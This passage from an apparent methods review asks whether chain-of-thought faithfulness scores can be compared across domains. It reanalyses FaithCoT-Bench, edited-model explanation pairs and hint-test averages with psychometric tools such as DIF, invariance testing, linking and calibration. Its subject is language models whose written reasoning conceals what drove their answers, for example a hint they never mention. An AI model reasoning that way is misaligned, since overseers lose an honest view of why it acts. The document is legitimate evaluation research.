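They then flag that test and all those above it in the list. Suppose the five smallest of the 36 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0011, 0.0035, 0.009 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first five ranks are 0.0014, 0.0028, 0.0042, 0.0056 and 0.0069, so the procedure flags three tests. Using no correction would flag all five, and a Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/36, would flag two. Kim's *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning* compares three adjustments of this kind across four DIF methods. Researchers should choose an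 adjustment before seeing the results.

With thousands of traces, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so a test should be flagged only if its DIF also meets a minimum size. For the judges, the constructed study is expected to yield about 1,240 influenced answers per domain. If a judge passes around 70% of them and traces on the same question correlate at 0.28, the 95% interval for delta will be roughly ±0.55. If the true delta is 2, the estimate would then exceed the ETS threshold of 1.5 more than nine times in ten. For a single kind of hint, with 250 answers per domain, the interval is roughly ±1.2, which is too wide to detect much besides very large DIF. Both intervals apply only to the 12 models in the study, because they leave out variation between models.

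If the true delta is exactly 1.5, the estimate will exceed the threshold only about half the time, however large the sample, because it is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. This may be one reason why Zwick finds that the ETS rule for large DIF often misses it even in large samples. A researcher who wants to show that a judge is comparable across domains should therefore report the interval for delta and check that all of it lies within an acceptable range, such as −1 to 1, rather than rely on the absence of flags.

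Even then, the two judges could share a bias. If both are language models that accept a vague mention of an expert more readily in ethical reasoning than in arithmetic, the two will agree and every delta will be near zero. Detecting this bias requires a matching variable that doesn't come from the judges, such as labels for traces whose faithfulness is already known.

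## Checking scores against faithfulness labels in each domain

Invariance tests and DIF analyses compare metrics with one another, so they can't show whether what the metrics have in common is faithfulness or something else, such as how easily the model changes its answer.

A label is a verdict on a trace's faithfulness that comes from outside the metrics. With labels, a researcher can calculate a metric's parameters in each domain directly:

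- intercept = average score of unfaithful traces
- loading = average score of faithful traces − average score of unfaithful traces

Checking scores against faithfulness labels doesn't require an anchor, but the labels have to mean the same thing in every domain. If near-indifference raised every probe's score in ethics, the researcher would see unfaithful ethical traces score higher than unfaithful arithmetic ones.

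Researchers have made such labels in two main ways.

| | Expert annotation | Edited models |
|---|---|---|
| Text to label | Reasoning that the model wrote | Usually explanations that researchers wrote to fit an edit |
| Basis for the label | People's reading of the trace | A fact that researchers gave to the model |
| Main risk | People may rate how coherent the text is | The model may ignore the edit |

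### Expert labels in four domains

*FaithCoT-Bench* is the main source of expert labels. It covers logic (LogiQA), factual questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra word problems (AQuA) and biomedical questions from a very difficult exam (HLE-Bio). Its more than 1,000 traces come from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two experts labelled each trace independently, discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and discarded those they couldn't resolve.

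The share of unfaithful traces varied widely within domains. The experts marked 18% of traces on easy LogiQA questions as unfaithful, and 38% on hard ones. In biology, the rate was 20% on questions the benchmark classes as in-distribution and 74% on the others. A domain's average therefore depends heavily on which questions a study includes.

The benchmark then tested eleven ways of detecting unfaithful traces. Two are simple baselines, five change the reasoning or the order of the answer options, two use the model's output probabilities, and two ask a language model to judge. The main results are F1 scores:

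F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

where a hit is an unfaithful trace that the detector flags. The published scores are multiplied by 100. Inserting mistakes into Llama's reasoning has an F1 of 66.7 on AQuA and 60.7 on TruthfulQA, which looks like similar performance in mathematics and factual questions.

F1 depends on p, the share of traces that are unfaithful. A rule that flags every trace has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). The following reanalysis calculates p for Llama from the published accuracy, F1 and kappa of several detectors, which together determine the underlying counts. The kappas measure agreement with the experts and are also multiplied by 100.

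| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA | HLE-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful traces | 22 of 76 (29%) | 33 of 87 (38%) | 39 of 90 (43%) | 20 of 28 (71%) |
| F1 from flagging every trace | 45 | 55 | 60 | 83 |
| Inserted mistakes, F1 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 60.7 | 51.6 |
| Inserted mistakes, kappa | 54.0 | 12.3 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Answer tracing, F1 | 30.8 | 45.9 | 50.5 | 76.2 |
| Answer tracing, kappa | −3.3 | −15.6 | −13.2 | 5.4 |

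On TruthfulQA, inserting mistakes does no better on F1 than flagging every trace, and its kappa is far below the 54.0 it reaches on AQuA. Answer tracing, which tracks the probability of the answer over the course of the reasoning, has an F1 of 76.2 in biology mainly because it flags 22 of the 28 traces. Flagging all 28 would give a higher F1 than any detector in the benchmark, including the best judge, which scores 79.2.

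F1 depends on the share of traces that are unfaithful, so it can differ between domains even when a detector performs equally well in both. For example, a hypothetical detector that catches 70% of unfaithful traces and wrongly flags 30% of faithful ones would have an F1 of 57 on the AQuA traces and 77 on the biology traces. Kappa also depends on the share of unfaithful traces, though here it would be 35 for both.

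*FaithCoT-Bench* concludes that inserting mistakes works well in mathematics, where each step depends closely on the last. The results for Llama and GPT-4o-mini fit this conclusion, but Qwen's kappa on AQuA is 10.7, lower than in the other three domains. The paper cites an F1 of 59.2 for Qwen on AQuA as evidence of strong performance, but the accuracy and kappa for the same test imply an F1 of 29.2, so the published figure is probably a misprint.

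These sets are small enough for chance to affect the results. The benchmark's random baseline should have a kappa near zero, but it ranges from −21.2 to 6.5 across the 16 combinations of model and domain.

### A step-removal score that ranks traces backwards

The benchmark's release includes a step-removal score for the two open models, Llama and Qwen:

score = average over steps of |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps but one)|.

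The score is high when removing a step changes the answer's probability a lot, so faithful traces should score higher. Angdembay and colleagues compared the score with the expert labels on 633 traces using the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful trace scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. A score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. The step-removal score had an AUROC of 0.349 (95% interval 0.305 to 0.389), so it ranked unfaithful traces higher more often than not.

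The size of this reversal depends on whether the answer was correct.

| | Average score, faithful | Average score, unfaithful | Loading | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (363 traces) | 0.230 | 0.405 | −0.175 | 0.333 |
| Incorrect answers (270 traces) | 0.371 | 0.397 | −0.026 | 0.470 |

Each loading is the difference between the published averages for faithful and unfaithful traces. The intercept, which is the average for unfaithful traces, hardly changes between the rows, but the loading changes a great deal. On correct answers, faithful traces clearly score worse than unfaithful ones, and on incorrect answers the score is almost unrelated to the label.

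Domains with different accuracy will therefore have different average scores even if their traces are equally faithful. The table below applies the four published averages to two invented domains. Its second half also uses the experts' finding that about 80% of traces with correct answers and 46% of those with incorrect answers were faithful.

| | Easy domain | Hard domain |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 40% |
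| **Equal faithfulness** | | |
| Faithful traces | 70% | 70% |
| Average score | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| **Faithfulness that depends on correctness** | | |
| Faithful traces | 76% | 59% |
| Average score | 0.28 | 0.34 |

In the second case, the domain with more faithful reasoning gets the lower score, so a researcher who relied on the scores alone would rank the two domains in the wrong order.

Angdembay and colleagues explain the reversal by how much the answer depends on the written steps. When a step is missing, a model that has really solved the problem can often work out the answer again, so its score is low, while a justification written to fit a particular answer may no longer lead to it, so its score is high. This explanation fits the correct answers well. When the answer is wrong, even a model that reasoned faithfully may be unable to reproduce it without every step, which would explain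 why faithful traces score so much higher there.

Angdembay and colleagues also tested the score on traces where a hint had changed a wrong answer into the right one and the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But the faithful traces in this comparison came from problems the model had solved without help, and it could probably solve them again with a step missing. They acknowledge that the result supports the coupling explanation more than it independently confirms that the score is inversely related to faithfulness.

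The reversal in the data rules out using this score as a stand-in for the experts' judgment. It doesn't prove that the score is useless, because the experts may be judging something other than whether the answer depends on the written steps.

The relation also varies by domain. In biology, with about 40 traces per model, the reversed step-removal score and a rule that labels every wrong answer unfaithful were both near chance. Across all domains, however, this rule had an AUROC of 0.696, higher than any metric Angdembay and colleagues tested. The biology sample is too small to tell whether that domain is really different.

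### A judge that does best in mathematics

Angdembay and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the unfaithfulness of 1,303 traces from 0 to 100. They gave it the question, the answer options and the full response, but not the correct answer. Its AUROC for detecting unfaithful traces was 0.782, making it the only detector to beat the rule based on wrong answers.

| AUROC of the judge | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
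|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.905 | 0.880 |
| LogiQA | 0.799 | 0.624 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.724 | 0.604 |
| HLE-Bio | 0.714 | 0.636 |
| All domains | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The fall from 0.830 to 0.679 partly reflects a different mix of domains. Biology accounts for 29% of the incorrect answers but only 1.5% of the correct ones. The average fall within domains was 0.109, compared with 0.151 overall, so most of the fall remains. The biology figure for correct answers is based on only about 12 traces.

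The judge's performance varies at least as much between domains as between right and wrong answers. Among incorrect answers, it separates faithful from unfaithful traces well in mathematics but only slightly better than chance in factual questions. This judge would detect a real difference in faithfulness between two models much more easily on AQuA than on TruthfulQA.

Equal AUROCs wouldn't make the ratings comparable across domains, because raising or lowering every rating in a domain by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC or a rank correlation. Detecting such a shift requires the average ratings of faithful and unfaithful traces in each domain. Angdembay and colleagues report averages for the step-removal score by correctness but not by domain. The scores and labels are public, so anyone could calculate the averages for each domain.

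### Pairs of explanations from edited models

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) avoid human judgment by controlling what the model believes. They give one copy of a model the false claim that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false claim that she is a lawyer, then ask both whether she is a singer. Both should say no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

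The researchers score both explanations on the same copy of the model. Diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the metric gives the faithful explanation the better score, with a tie counting as half. Random scores would give 0.5. In the main experiment, the "edit" is a new fact in the prompt, and the researchers write the explanations themselves so that each one mentions the relevant fact.

There are four tasks. Fact-checking uses questions like the one about Rihanna. In the analogy task, a model can match Paris with France because Paris is the capital of France or merely because it is a French city. In object counting, the edits change which objects belong to a category but leave the total the same. Multi-hop questions require several facts, such as how many children each of two actors has. Each cell gives the result for Qwen2.5-7B, then Gemma-2-9B.

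| Task | Truncation | Dots | Inserted mistake | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.559 / 0.598 |
| Analogy | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.318 / 0.939 |
| Object counting | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.539 / 0.506 |
| Multi-hop | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.442 / 0.488 |

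On fact-checking, truncation and dots usually give the faithful explanation the better score, while the other metrics are close to chance. On object counting, the same two metrics work well for Gemma but only modestly for Qwen. On multi-hop questions, truncation falls below 0.5 for both models, and dots is the only metric in the table that scores above chance for both. The two explanations in a multi-hop pair share most of their wording and reasoning, which makes them harder to tell apart.

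The analogy results are unreliable because the edits often failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by testing whether the faithful explanation was less surprising to the model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, perhaps because the edits contradict well-known facts about capital cities.

Dots comes out best overall, but its success may have little to do with whether the answer depends on the reasoning. In one variant, the researchers replaced each explanation with the same three dots. If the model gives the same answer with both explanations, the difference between their scores is

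[P(answer | faithful) − P(answer | dots)] − [P(answer | unfaithful) − P(answer | dots)]

= P(answer | faithful) − P(answer | unfaithful).

The dots cancel, so the explanation that makes the model more confident gets the better score. A model is likely to be more confident when the explanation agrees with the fact in its prompt. The published results fit this account. Qwen's diagnosticity on fact-checking was 0.948 whether the filler was dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks. The main experiment replaced each character with dots, so the filler differed in length between explanations and cancelled less exactly.

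For Qwen, using explanations that the model wrote itself also reduced the diagnosticity of dots, from 0.828 to 0.485 on fact-checking and from 0.682 to 0.507 on multi-hop questions. Despite these falls, Zaman and Srivastava found no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation when averaging over the four tasks. Changing the model's weights instead of its prompt reduced the fact-checking result to 0.498, although those edits succeeded much less often.

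Most of these metrics originally recorded only whether the answer changed. In that form, the four metrics that change the reasoning all scored between 0.444 and 0.571 for Qwen on every task. Measuring the change in probability gave better results in most cases, so the table's results for dots may not apply to a study that counts changed answers.

### Whether the labels mean the same thing everywhere

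The labels need the same scrutiny as the metrics. *FaithCoT-Bench* asks experts to judge whether reasoning reflects the model's internal process, but they can only read the text. The most common sign of unfaithfulness they recorded was a skipped step, at 24% of cases, followed by an explanation that supported the chosen option and neglected the others, at 20%. Either could appear in a faithful but careless account. A skipped step is also probably easier to notice in algebra than in specialist biology.

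Some labels look doubtful. In one published example, a model says the word "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concludes that it didn't originally stand for a phrase. The experts marked this as unfaithful, saying it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion seems to follow from what came before it.

Knowing whether the answer was correct may have influenced the experts. Their instructions were not to judge correctness and don't mention an answer key, but readers can often tell when an answer is wrong. GPT-4o-mini wasn't given the key, and its unfaithfulness ratings still predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684. If experts are harsher on traces they recognise as wrong, the bias will be strongest in domains where mistakes are easy to spot.

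Angdembay and colleagues respond that the difference between correct and incorrect answers remains when they use the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label. This is weak evidence, because the two sets of labels agree on 95.7% of traces and presumably come from the same experts. The hint traces are better evidence, because no annotators labeled them and they all end in correct answers. But their labels count a trace that omits the hint as unfaithful, and as Zaman and Srivastava argue, such a trace may only be incomplete.

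The experts' agreement ranged from a kappa of 81.0 to 97.2 across domains. Random labelling errors shrink a metric's estimated loading. If half the traces were unfaithful and the two experts made independent errors at the same rate, a kappa of 81.0 would mean that each mislabelled about 5% of traces, which would shrink the loading by 10%. A kappa of 97.2 would mean a reduction of about 1%. These reductions are too small to explain the differences between domains above, but the published kappas describe agreement after discussion, so independent agreement was probably lower and the shrinkage larger. Kappa also doesn't detect errors that both experts share.

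The labels have also changed over time. The benchmark's paper reports 185 unfaithful traces with correct answers, while the release that Angdembay and colleagues used has 107, despite containing more traces overall. The share of unfaithful traces with wrong answers rises from 52% to 69% as a result. Until July 2026, the documentation swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers, so anyone who relied on it would have attributed each group's results to the other.

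The two sets of labels include reasonable substitutes for arithmetic (AQuA and object counting) and factual questions that overlap with commonsense, but nothing comparable for ethical tasks or code. This means no one can use published labels to check whether a score of 0.6 means the same thing in arithmetic as in ethics.

Edited pairs could probably fill part of this gap. For example, a researcher could tell one copy of a model that a job applicant lied about their qualifications, and another copy that the applicant had harassed a colleague. If both copies reject the applicant, the reason given to one would be an unfaithful explanation of the other's decision. For code, the researcher could tell one copy that a library has a security flaw and the other that its licence forbids commercial use. The researcher would also have to check that removing each fact changes the decision, and repeat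 this test several times in the ethical case because the decision could change by chance.

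## What to do when scores are not comparable

If a probe such as the gradient share fails one of these tests in ethics, the researcher can drop or replace it, keep it but let its parameters differ between domains, link the domains through an anchor, calibrate the scores in each domain to labels, or report the domains separately. It makes sense to try these in roughly that order, reporting the domains separately only if the other options fail.

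### Dropping a probe or freeing its parameters

If the fault has a known cause, such as a program that misreads long ethical answers, the researcher should fix it and then run the probe again.

Dropping the probe has bigger drawbacks. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, which reviews the options for surveys across countries, warns that a study may have too few indicators to drop one. The constructed study has only four. Without the gradient share, the remaining three are too few to test the model's fit, and any shift caused by chance answer changes would affect all three. The researcher could drop ethics instead and compare the other three domains, but ethics may be the domain that matters most.

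Partial invariance keeps the probe but frees its intercept, its loading or both to differ across domains, while the other probes' parameters stay equal. This is acceptable under a common rule if at least half the indicators of a latent variable work the same way across domains. In the constructed example, freeing the gradient share's intercept leaves three of the four probes equal, and estimated faithfulness is half a standard deviation higher in ethics. The rival account, in which the gradient share is sound and the other three probes have shifted, would fail this rule. But the rule only counts probes, so it can favor the wrong account if those three share a fault.

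With more than two domains, each comparison may also rest on different probes. For example, if the gradient share shifts only in ethics and truncation shifts only in code, arithmetic and ethics can be compared using truncation, dots and inserted mistakes, but ethics and code can be compared using only dots and inserted mistakes. If the probes measure slightly different things, the two comparisons involve slightly different quantities.

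### Linking two domains through an anchor

Educational testers have long converted scores from one test to the scale of another. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) describes the usual methods. In the simplest, the same pupils take both tests, and the analyst rescales one set of scores to have the same mean and standard deviation as the other.

Matching the average scores across domains assumes that the models are equally faithful in each one. Using the same 12 models in every domain does not guarantee this, because a model may be more faithful in arithmetic than in ethics. Rescaling the scores would then erase a real difference.

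Another method is to give each group of pupils a different test plus a shared anchor test. For traces, the anchor is a probe that works the same way in both domains. The National Research Council requires the anchor to have the same content as the tests it links, so a hint test shouldn't link two truncation scores.

A researcher can also use regression to predict a model's ethics score from its arithmetic score. This method, called projection, doesn't assume that the two scores measure the same thing. It could help someone who has only tested a new model on arithmetic, but it can't show whether the model is more faithful in arithmetic or in ethics.

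Links between school tests have a mixed record. In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study used 21 groups of about 5,000 pupils each to put eight reading tests on one scale. The links were reasonably accurate, but they differed by racial group, and the tests had changed so much by publication that the study was already obsolete. A later link from North Carolina's mathematics test to the national assessment worked well for statewide averages, but it needed separate adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, which made it unsuitable for individual pupils. A link estimated by pooling 12 models could likewise be accurate on average but wrong for an individual model.

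Links also go out of date when people have a reason to raise one of the scores. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests, which had consequences for schools, than on the national assessment, which had none. If developers trained models to do well on one faithfulness metric, any link to that metric would have to be estimated again.

Congress asked whether a single scale could cover the country's state and commercial tests, and the National Research Council concluded that this was not feasible. It also concluded that linking fewer tests would help little unless they were very similar in content, format and use. The Council's extreme example was a formula linking a reading test to a mathematics test, which is possible but would produce ambiguous scores. Arithmetic and ethics traces are a less extreme case, because the quantity to be linked is faithfulness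 rather than skill at the task, but their formats and contents still differ a great deal.

### Calibrating each domain to labels

Labelled traces give the researcher an intercept and a loading for each domain without an anchor. Ignoring noise, the conversion is

faithfulness = (score − intercept) / loading.

In the invented example from the opening section, the intercept and loading were 0.10 and 0.80 in arithmetic, and 0.30 and 0.40 in commonsense. An average score of 0.82 in arithmetic gives 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. An average of 0.66 in commonsense gives 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9. The gap of 0.16 disappears, as it should. We can also convert commonsense scores directly to the arithmetic scale:

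arithmetic equivalent = 2 × commonsense score − 0.5.

However, the researcher has to estimate the loadings. This table shows the faithfulness they would recover if a loading were wrong by 0.1 and everything else were right.

| True faithfulness | Arithmetic, loading taken as 0.70 | Arithmetic, 0.90 | Commonsense, 0.30 | Commonsense, 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
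| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.72 |

The same error distorts the commonsense estimate more because the true loading there is smaller. If the researcher assumes a loading of 0.50, commonsense reasoning looks 0.18 less faithful than arithmetic when the true faithfulness of both is 0.9. On the arithmetic scale, that gap is 0.14, only slightly smaller than the 0.16 gap in the raw scores. If the researcher assumes 0.30, commonsense looks 0.30 more faithful than arithmetic, with an impossible value of 1.20.

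If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 among both faithful and unfaithful traces, estimating the loading with a 95% interval of ±0.1 requires about 50 labeled traces of each kind in each domain, and ±0.05 requires about 200. *FaithCoT-Bench* has 28 biology traces for Llama, 20 of them unfaithful, which would give an interval of about ±0.2.

Calibration also magnifies noise. An error of 0.05 in an average score becomes an error of 0.06 in arithmetic faithfulness and 0.125 in commonsense faithfulness. The National Research Council warns of the same problem with school tests. A score from a less reliable test keeps its large margin of error after conversion to a more reliable test's scale, and users may overlook that margin.

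### Why normalizing the scores doesn't help

Normalizing scores within each domain requires neither labels nor anchors, but it does not replace the methods that use them. The most common way to normalize is to subtract the domain's average from each score and divide by the domain's standard deviation. Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, point out that the resulting score only gives a position within one's own sample.

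Standardizing scores within each domain removes differences in the metric's intercept and loading, but it also removes true differences in average faithfulness, because every domain then averages zero. Suppose faithfulness averages 0.8 in arithmetic and 0.4 in ethics, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. If the metric has no noise, a trace with a faithfulness of 0.6 gets a standardized score of −1 in arithmetic and +1 in ethics.

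Standardizing within each model, by subtracting its average across domains, causes a different problem. *Do Within-Subject Standardized Indices of Societal Culture Distort Reality?* warns that the equivalent procedure in surveys can misrepresent a variable's range and create spurious relationships. With four domains, each model's adjusted scores must sum to zero, so a high score in arithmetic lowers its adjusted scores in the other domains. If the original scores were unrelated across domains and equally variable, the adjusted scores for any two domains would correlate at −0.33.

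Dividing by a domain's maximum is no safer. In the two-domain example, the raw scores are equal at a faithfulness of 0.5, but dividing them by the highest possible scores, 0.90 and 0.70, gives 0.56 and 0.71. Subtracting the minimum first would give the right answer only if the minimum and maximum are the scores of completely unfaithful and completely faithful traces. A researcher who uses the highest observed score assumes that the highest-scoring traces in the two domains are equally faithful, which is part of what the researcher has to show. Fischer and Milfont also discuss percent-of-maximum scores, which use the ends of the response scale instead. This would leave a truncation score unchanged, because it already runs from 0 to 1.

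In one setting, researchers can calculate the limits on a metric's scores. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) study a metric that removes words in the order an explanation ranks them and averages the fall in the model's output. On one dataset, the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Even perfect explanations of two simple models that add up four inputs score 0.75 and 0.90, because the second model relies on fewer inputs. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compare models on this metric.

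They propose searching for the orderings with the lowest and highest scores, then calculating

normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Both correct rankings now score 1. For a single model and input, this can't change the order of two explanations, but it can change how models compare.

Equal end points don't guarantee that scores between them are comparable, though. Edin and colleagues also give two models that combine inputs in pairs. The first loses a pair's contribution only when both inputs are removed, and the second loses it when either is removed. Averaged over all orderings of the four inputs, a random ranking has a normalized score of 0.33 on the first model and 0.67 on the second, so an explanation with no information would look twice as faithful on the second.

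A researcher can search all 24 orderings of four inputs for the best and worst, but can't do the same for chains of thought, because there is no comparable list of all the chains a model could have written.

### Whether failed tests matter

Survey researchers disagree about how seriously to take a failed invariance test. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, call non-invariance an overstated problem and argue that many failures have an arithmetic cause. Welzel, in *Measurement Equivalence?*, explains that when a country's average is near the end of a closed scale, people's answers there have less room to vary together, so correlations shrink even if people understand the questions in the same way.

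The effect can be large for yes-or-no probes. If one probe changes 40% of answers and another changes 65%, their correlation can't exceed 0.60. With rates of 5% and 30%, the same gap, it can't exceed 0.35. Welzel and colleagues conclude that a failed test isn't evidence of different understanding and doesn't affect how a measure relates to other variables. They would rather judge a measure by what it predicts.

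In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) object that the critics haven't justified treating values as formative (explained below). They also point out that factor models for ordered categories avoid the problem near the ends of a scale, and argue that checking a measure against outside variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agree that factor analysis can mislead when data violate its assumptions, but they use simulations and survey data to show that biased scores can still have the expected relationships with other variables.

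In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) reply that they have proved mathematically and illustrated empirically that differing averages on closed scales produce non-invariance.

The arithmetical argument applies especially to faithfulness scores, because so many are near 0 or 1. The truncation score for easy science questions, for example, was 0.02. A domain like that could fail the test of equal loadings just because its scores are near the end of the scale, so the researcher should refit the data with a model for yes-or-no or bounded scores before concluding that the probe is at fault. But refitting doesn't make the raw averages comparable. If scores bunch up because the scale ends, a gap of 0.05 near zero may represent a much larger difference in faithfulness than the same gap in the middle.

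The claim that failures have no consequences is much weaker here. In the two-domain example, scores rise linearly with faithfulness in both domains. Ignoring noise, they therefore correlate with any outside variable exactly as strongly as faithfulness does within each domain, yet equally faithful traces can score 0.16 apart across domains. Welzel sets a stricter standard, under which equal scores should go with similar values of other variables in every group. This standard would expose the problem, because a score of 0.66 corresponds to a faithfulness of 0.9 in commonsense and 0.7 in arithmetic. To apply it, a researcher would need an outcome that means the same in both domains, such as the share of hidden influences an overseer catches, and could then use that outcome to calibrate the scores.

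### Indices and averages without invariance

Factor analysis treats indicators as reflecting a latent variable, so they should correlate. A formative measure is instead made up of its indicators, as a price index is made up of prices, and they need not correlate. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* defends one such measure, which combines answers on whether democracy essentially involves religious authorities interpreting the laws, the army replacing incompetent governments, and people obeying their rulers. Across nearly 60 countries, the loadings of these items varied in size and even in sign, so the measure failed the configural test.

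A faithfulness researcher could define an index as the share of five kinds of hint that a model acknowledges. The index would be clear, but it would describe only those five hints. A higher score in arithmetic than in another domain wouldn't show that arithmetic reasoning is more faithful in general. Even a comparison limited to those hints would require the judge to apply the same standard in both domains.

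The same article offers some evidence that failed tests can be harmless. In an alignment analysis of a measure of liberal ideas about democracy, 37% to 55% of countries had deviating intercepts, depending on the item, well above the usual limits. Simulations still recovered the countries' averages almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.98. However, the simulations used the alignment estimates as the true values, so they show that the method can recover averages from data like its own solution, but not that the solution was right.

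Some psychometricians go further and argue that groups can be compared without invariance. A study can report an average difference between groups even if the difference varies between indicators, just as a drug trial can report an average effect even if the drug helps some patients more than others. If everyone has agreed on a fixed set of indicators, it doesn't matter that a subset would give another answer. Removing an indicator that behaves differently may also remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure. On this view, there is no special reason to prefer partial invariance or alignment, because each relies on an untestable assumption about which differences to discount.

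Sühr and colleagues take the opposite position for AI evaluation. They say invariance is necessary for valid comparisons between populations, and that if invariance does not hold, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups.

The case for averaging depends on conditions that faithfulness studies rarely meet. These studies have no agreed set of probes, so the average depends on which ones the researcher chose. They also use few probes. Shifts in opposite directions may largely cancel across 50 test questions, but not across four probes when three share a mechanism. Whether a shift counts as a difference in faithfulness also depends on the definition of faithfulness, as with the low truncation scores on easy questions.

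Researchers can count disagreement between indicators as a source of uncertainty, a suggestion from this side of the debate that is useful whichever side is right. In the constructed example with four indicators, the estimated lead for ethics was 0.5 on each of three indicators and −0.2 on the fourth, the gradient share. The average is 0.33, and if we treat the four indicators as a sample of those the researcher might have used, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. Because this interval includes zero, a researcher who reported it would not claim to know which domain is more faithful or have to decide which indicator to trust.

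### When domains call for different kinds of faithfulness

A common scale may also be the wrong goal. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why metrics can disagree: researchers may have rival concepts of faithfulness, specify a shared concept differently, or measure the same specified quantity with different errors. Linking and calibration address only the last of these. Shanklin and colleagues argue that most existing disagreements are about specification, which should depend on how people will use the explanation.

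Their lending example shows how two uses can conflict. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A common method splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice listing the two largest factors would name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the borrowing alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. A notice meant to divide responsibility would therefore give different reasons for the same decision than one meant to help the applicant improve.

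The right metric for a chain of thought also depends on what is being checked. Truncation is suited to checking whether a calculation depended on its written steps, while a hint test is suited to checking ethical advice for a hidden influence, such as the user's stated politics. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but no formula can convert one to the other because they measure different quantities.

Choosing a different metric specification for each domain is easy to abuse, since a researcher could pick whichever one gives a good score. Researchers should justify each choice before computing the scores, based on how people will use the explanations.

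### What each result permits

The table assumes that the researcher has already refitted any scores that bunch near 0 or 1 with a suitable model.

| Result | What the researcher can report | What they can't claim |
|---|---|---|
| No invariance test | Scores by domain, with the probe and judge described | That equal scores mean equal faithfulness |
| Different specifications are justified | A separate score for each domain, with its specification | That one domain is more faithful |
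| Configural invariance fails | Each probe's results by domain | Anything about a shared faithfulness score |
| Loadings differ on most probes | Comparisons of models within a domain, if no second trait affects the scores | That training helped more in one domain |
| Loadings match, but intercepts differ on most probes | Whether faithfulness changed more in one domain than another | Which domain is more faithful |
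| One probe differs, and different kinds of probe agree on the rest | The average difference under partial invariance, and under each plausible anchor | A difference based on raw averages |
| Loadings and intercepts match, but all the probes use one method | The average difference, on the stated assumption that the method itself doesn't shift | That the assumption is true |
| Loadings and intercepts match across different methods | The average difference in the latent variable | That the latent variable is faithfulness, unless labels support it |
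| A judge shows large DIF | Rates by domain from each judge | A difference that only one judge finds |
| Labels give an intercept and loading in each domain | Recovered averages, with intervals that include the error in both parameters | That two single traces with equal scores are equally faithful |

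## Judging a safety claim that rests on a cross-task average

Researchers and developers often average faithfulness scores from several tasks or domains into a single figure. They then use this cross-task average to argue that one model's reasoning is more trustworthy than another's, or that a model's reasoning is good enough to rely on. Intercepts and loadings that differ across tasks can invalidate some of these arguments but not others, so it helps to know how the average was calculated and what must be true of it for the claim to hold.

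### How a hint-test average is built

The best-known hint-test averages come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The study tested models with six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. On average across the six kinds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

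Some answers move to the hinted option by chance, so the study adjusts the raw score:

α = 1 − q / [(n − 2) × p]

adjusted score = raw score / α, up to a maximum of 1.

Here p is how often the answer moves to the hinted option, q is how often it moves to some other unhinted option, and n is the number of options. With four options, p = 0.30 and q = 0.06, α is 0.9, so a raw score of 0.36 becomes 0.40. The adjustment assumes that a model changing its answer by chance is equally likely to move to any other option. A model biased toward the letter C will break that assumption, and by different amounts in different tasks.

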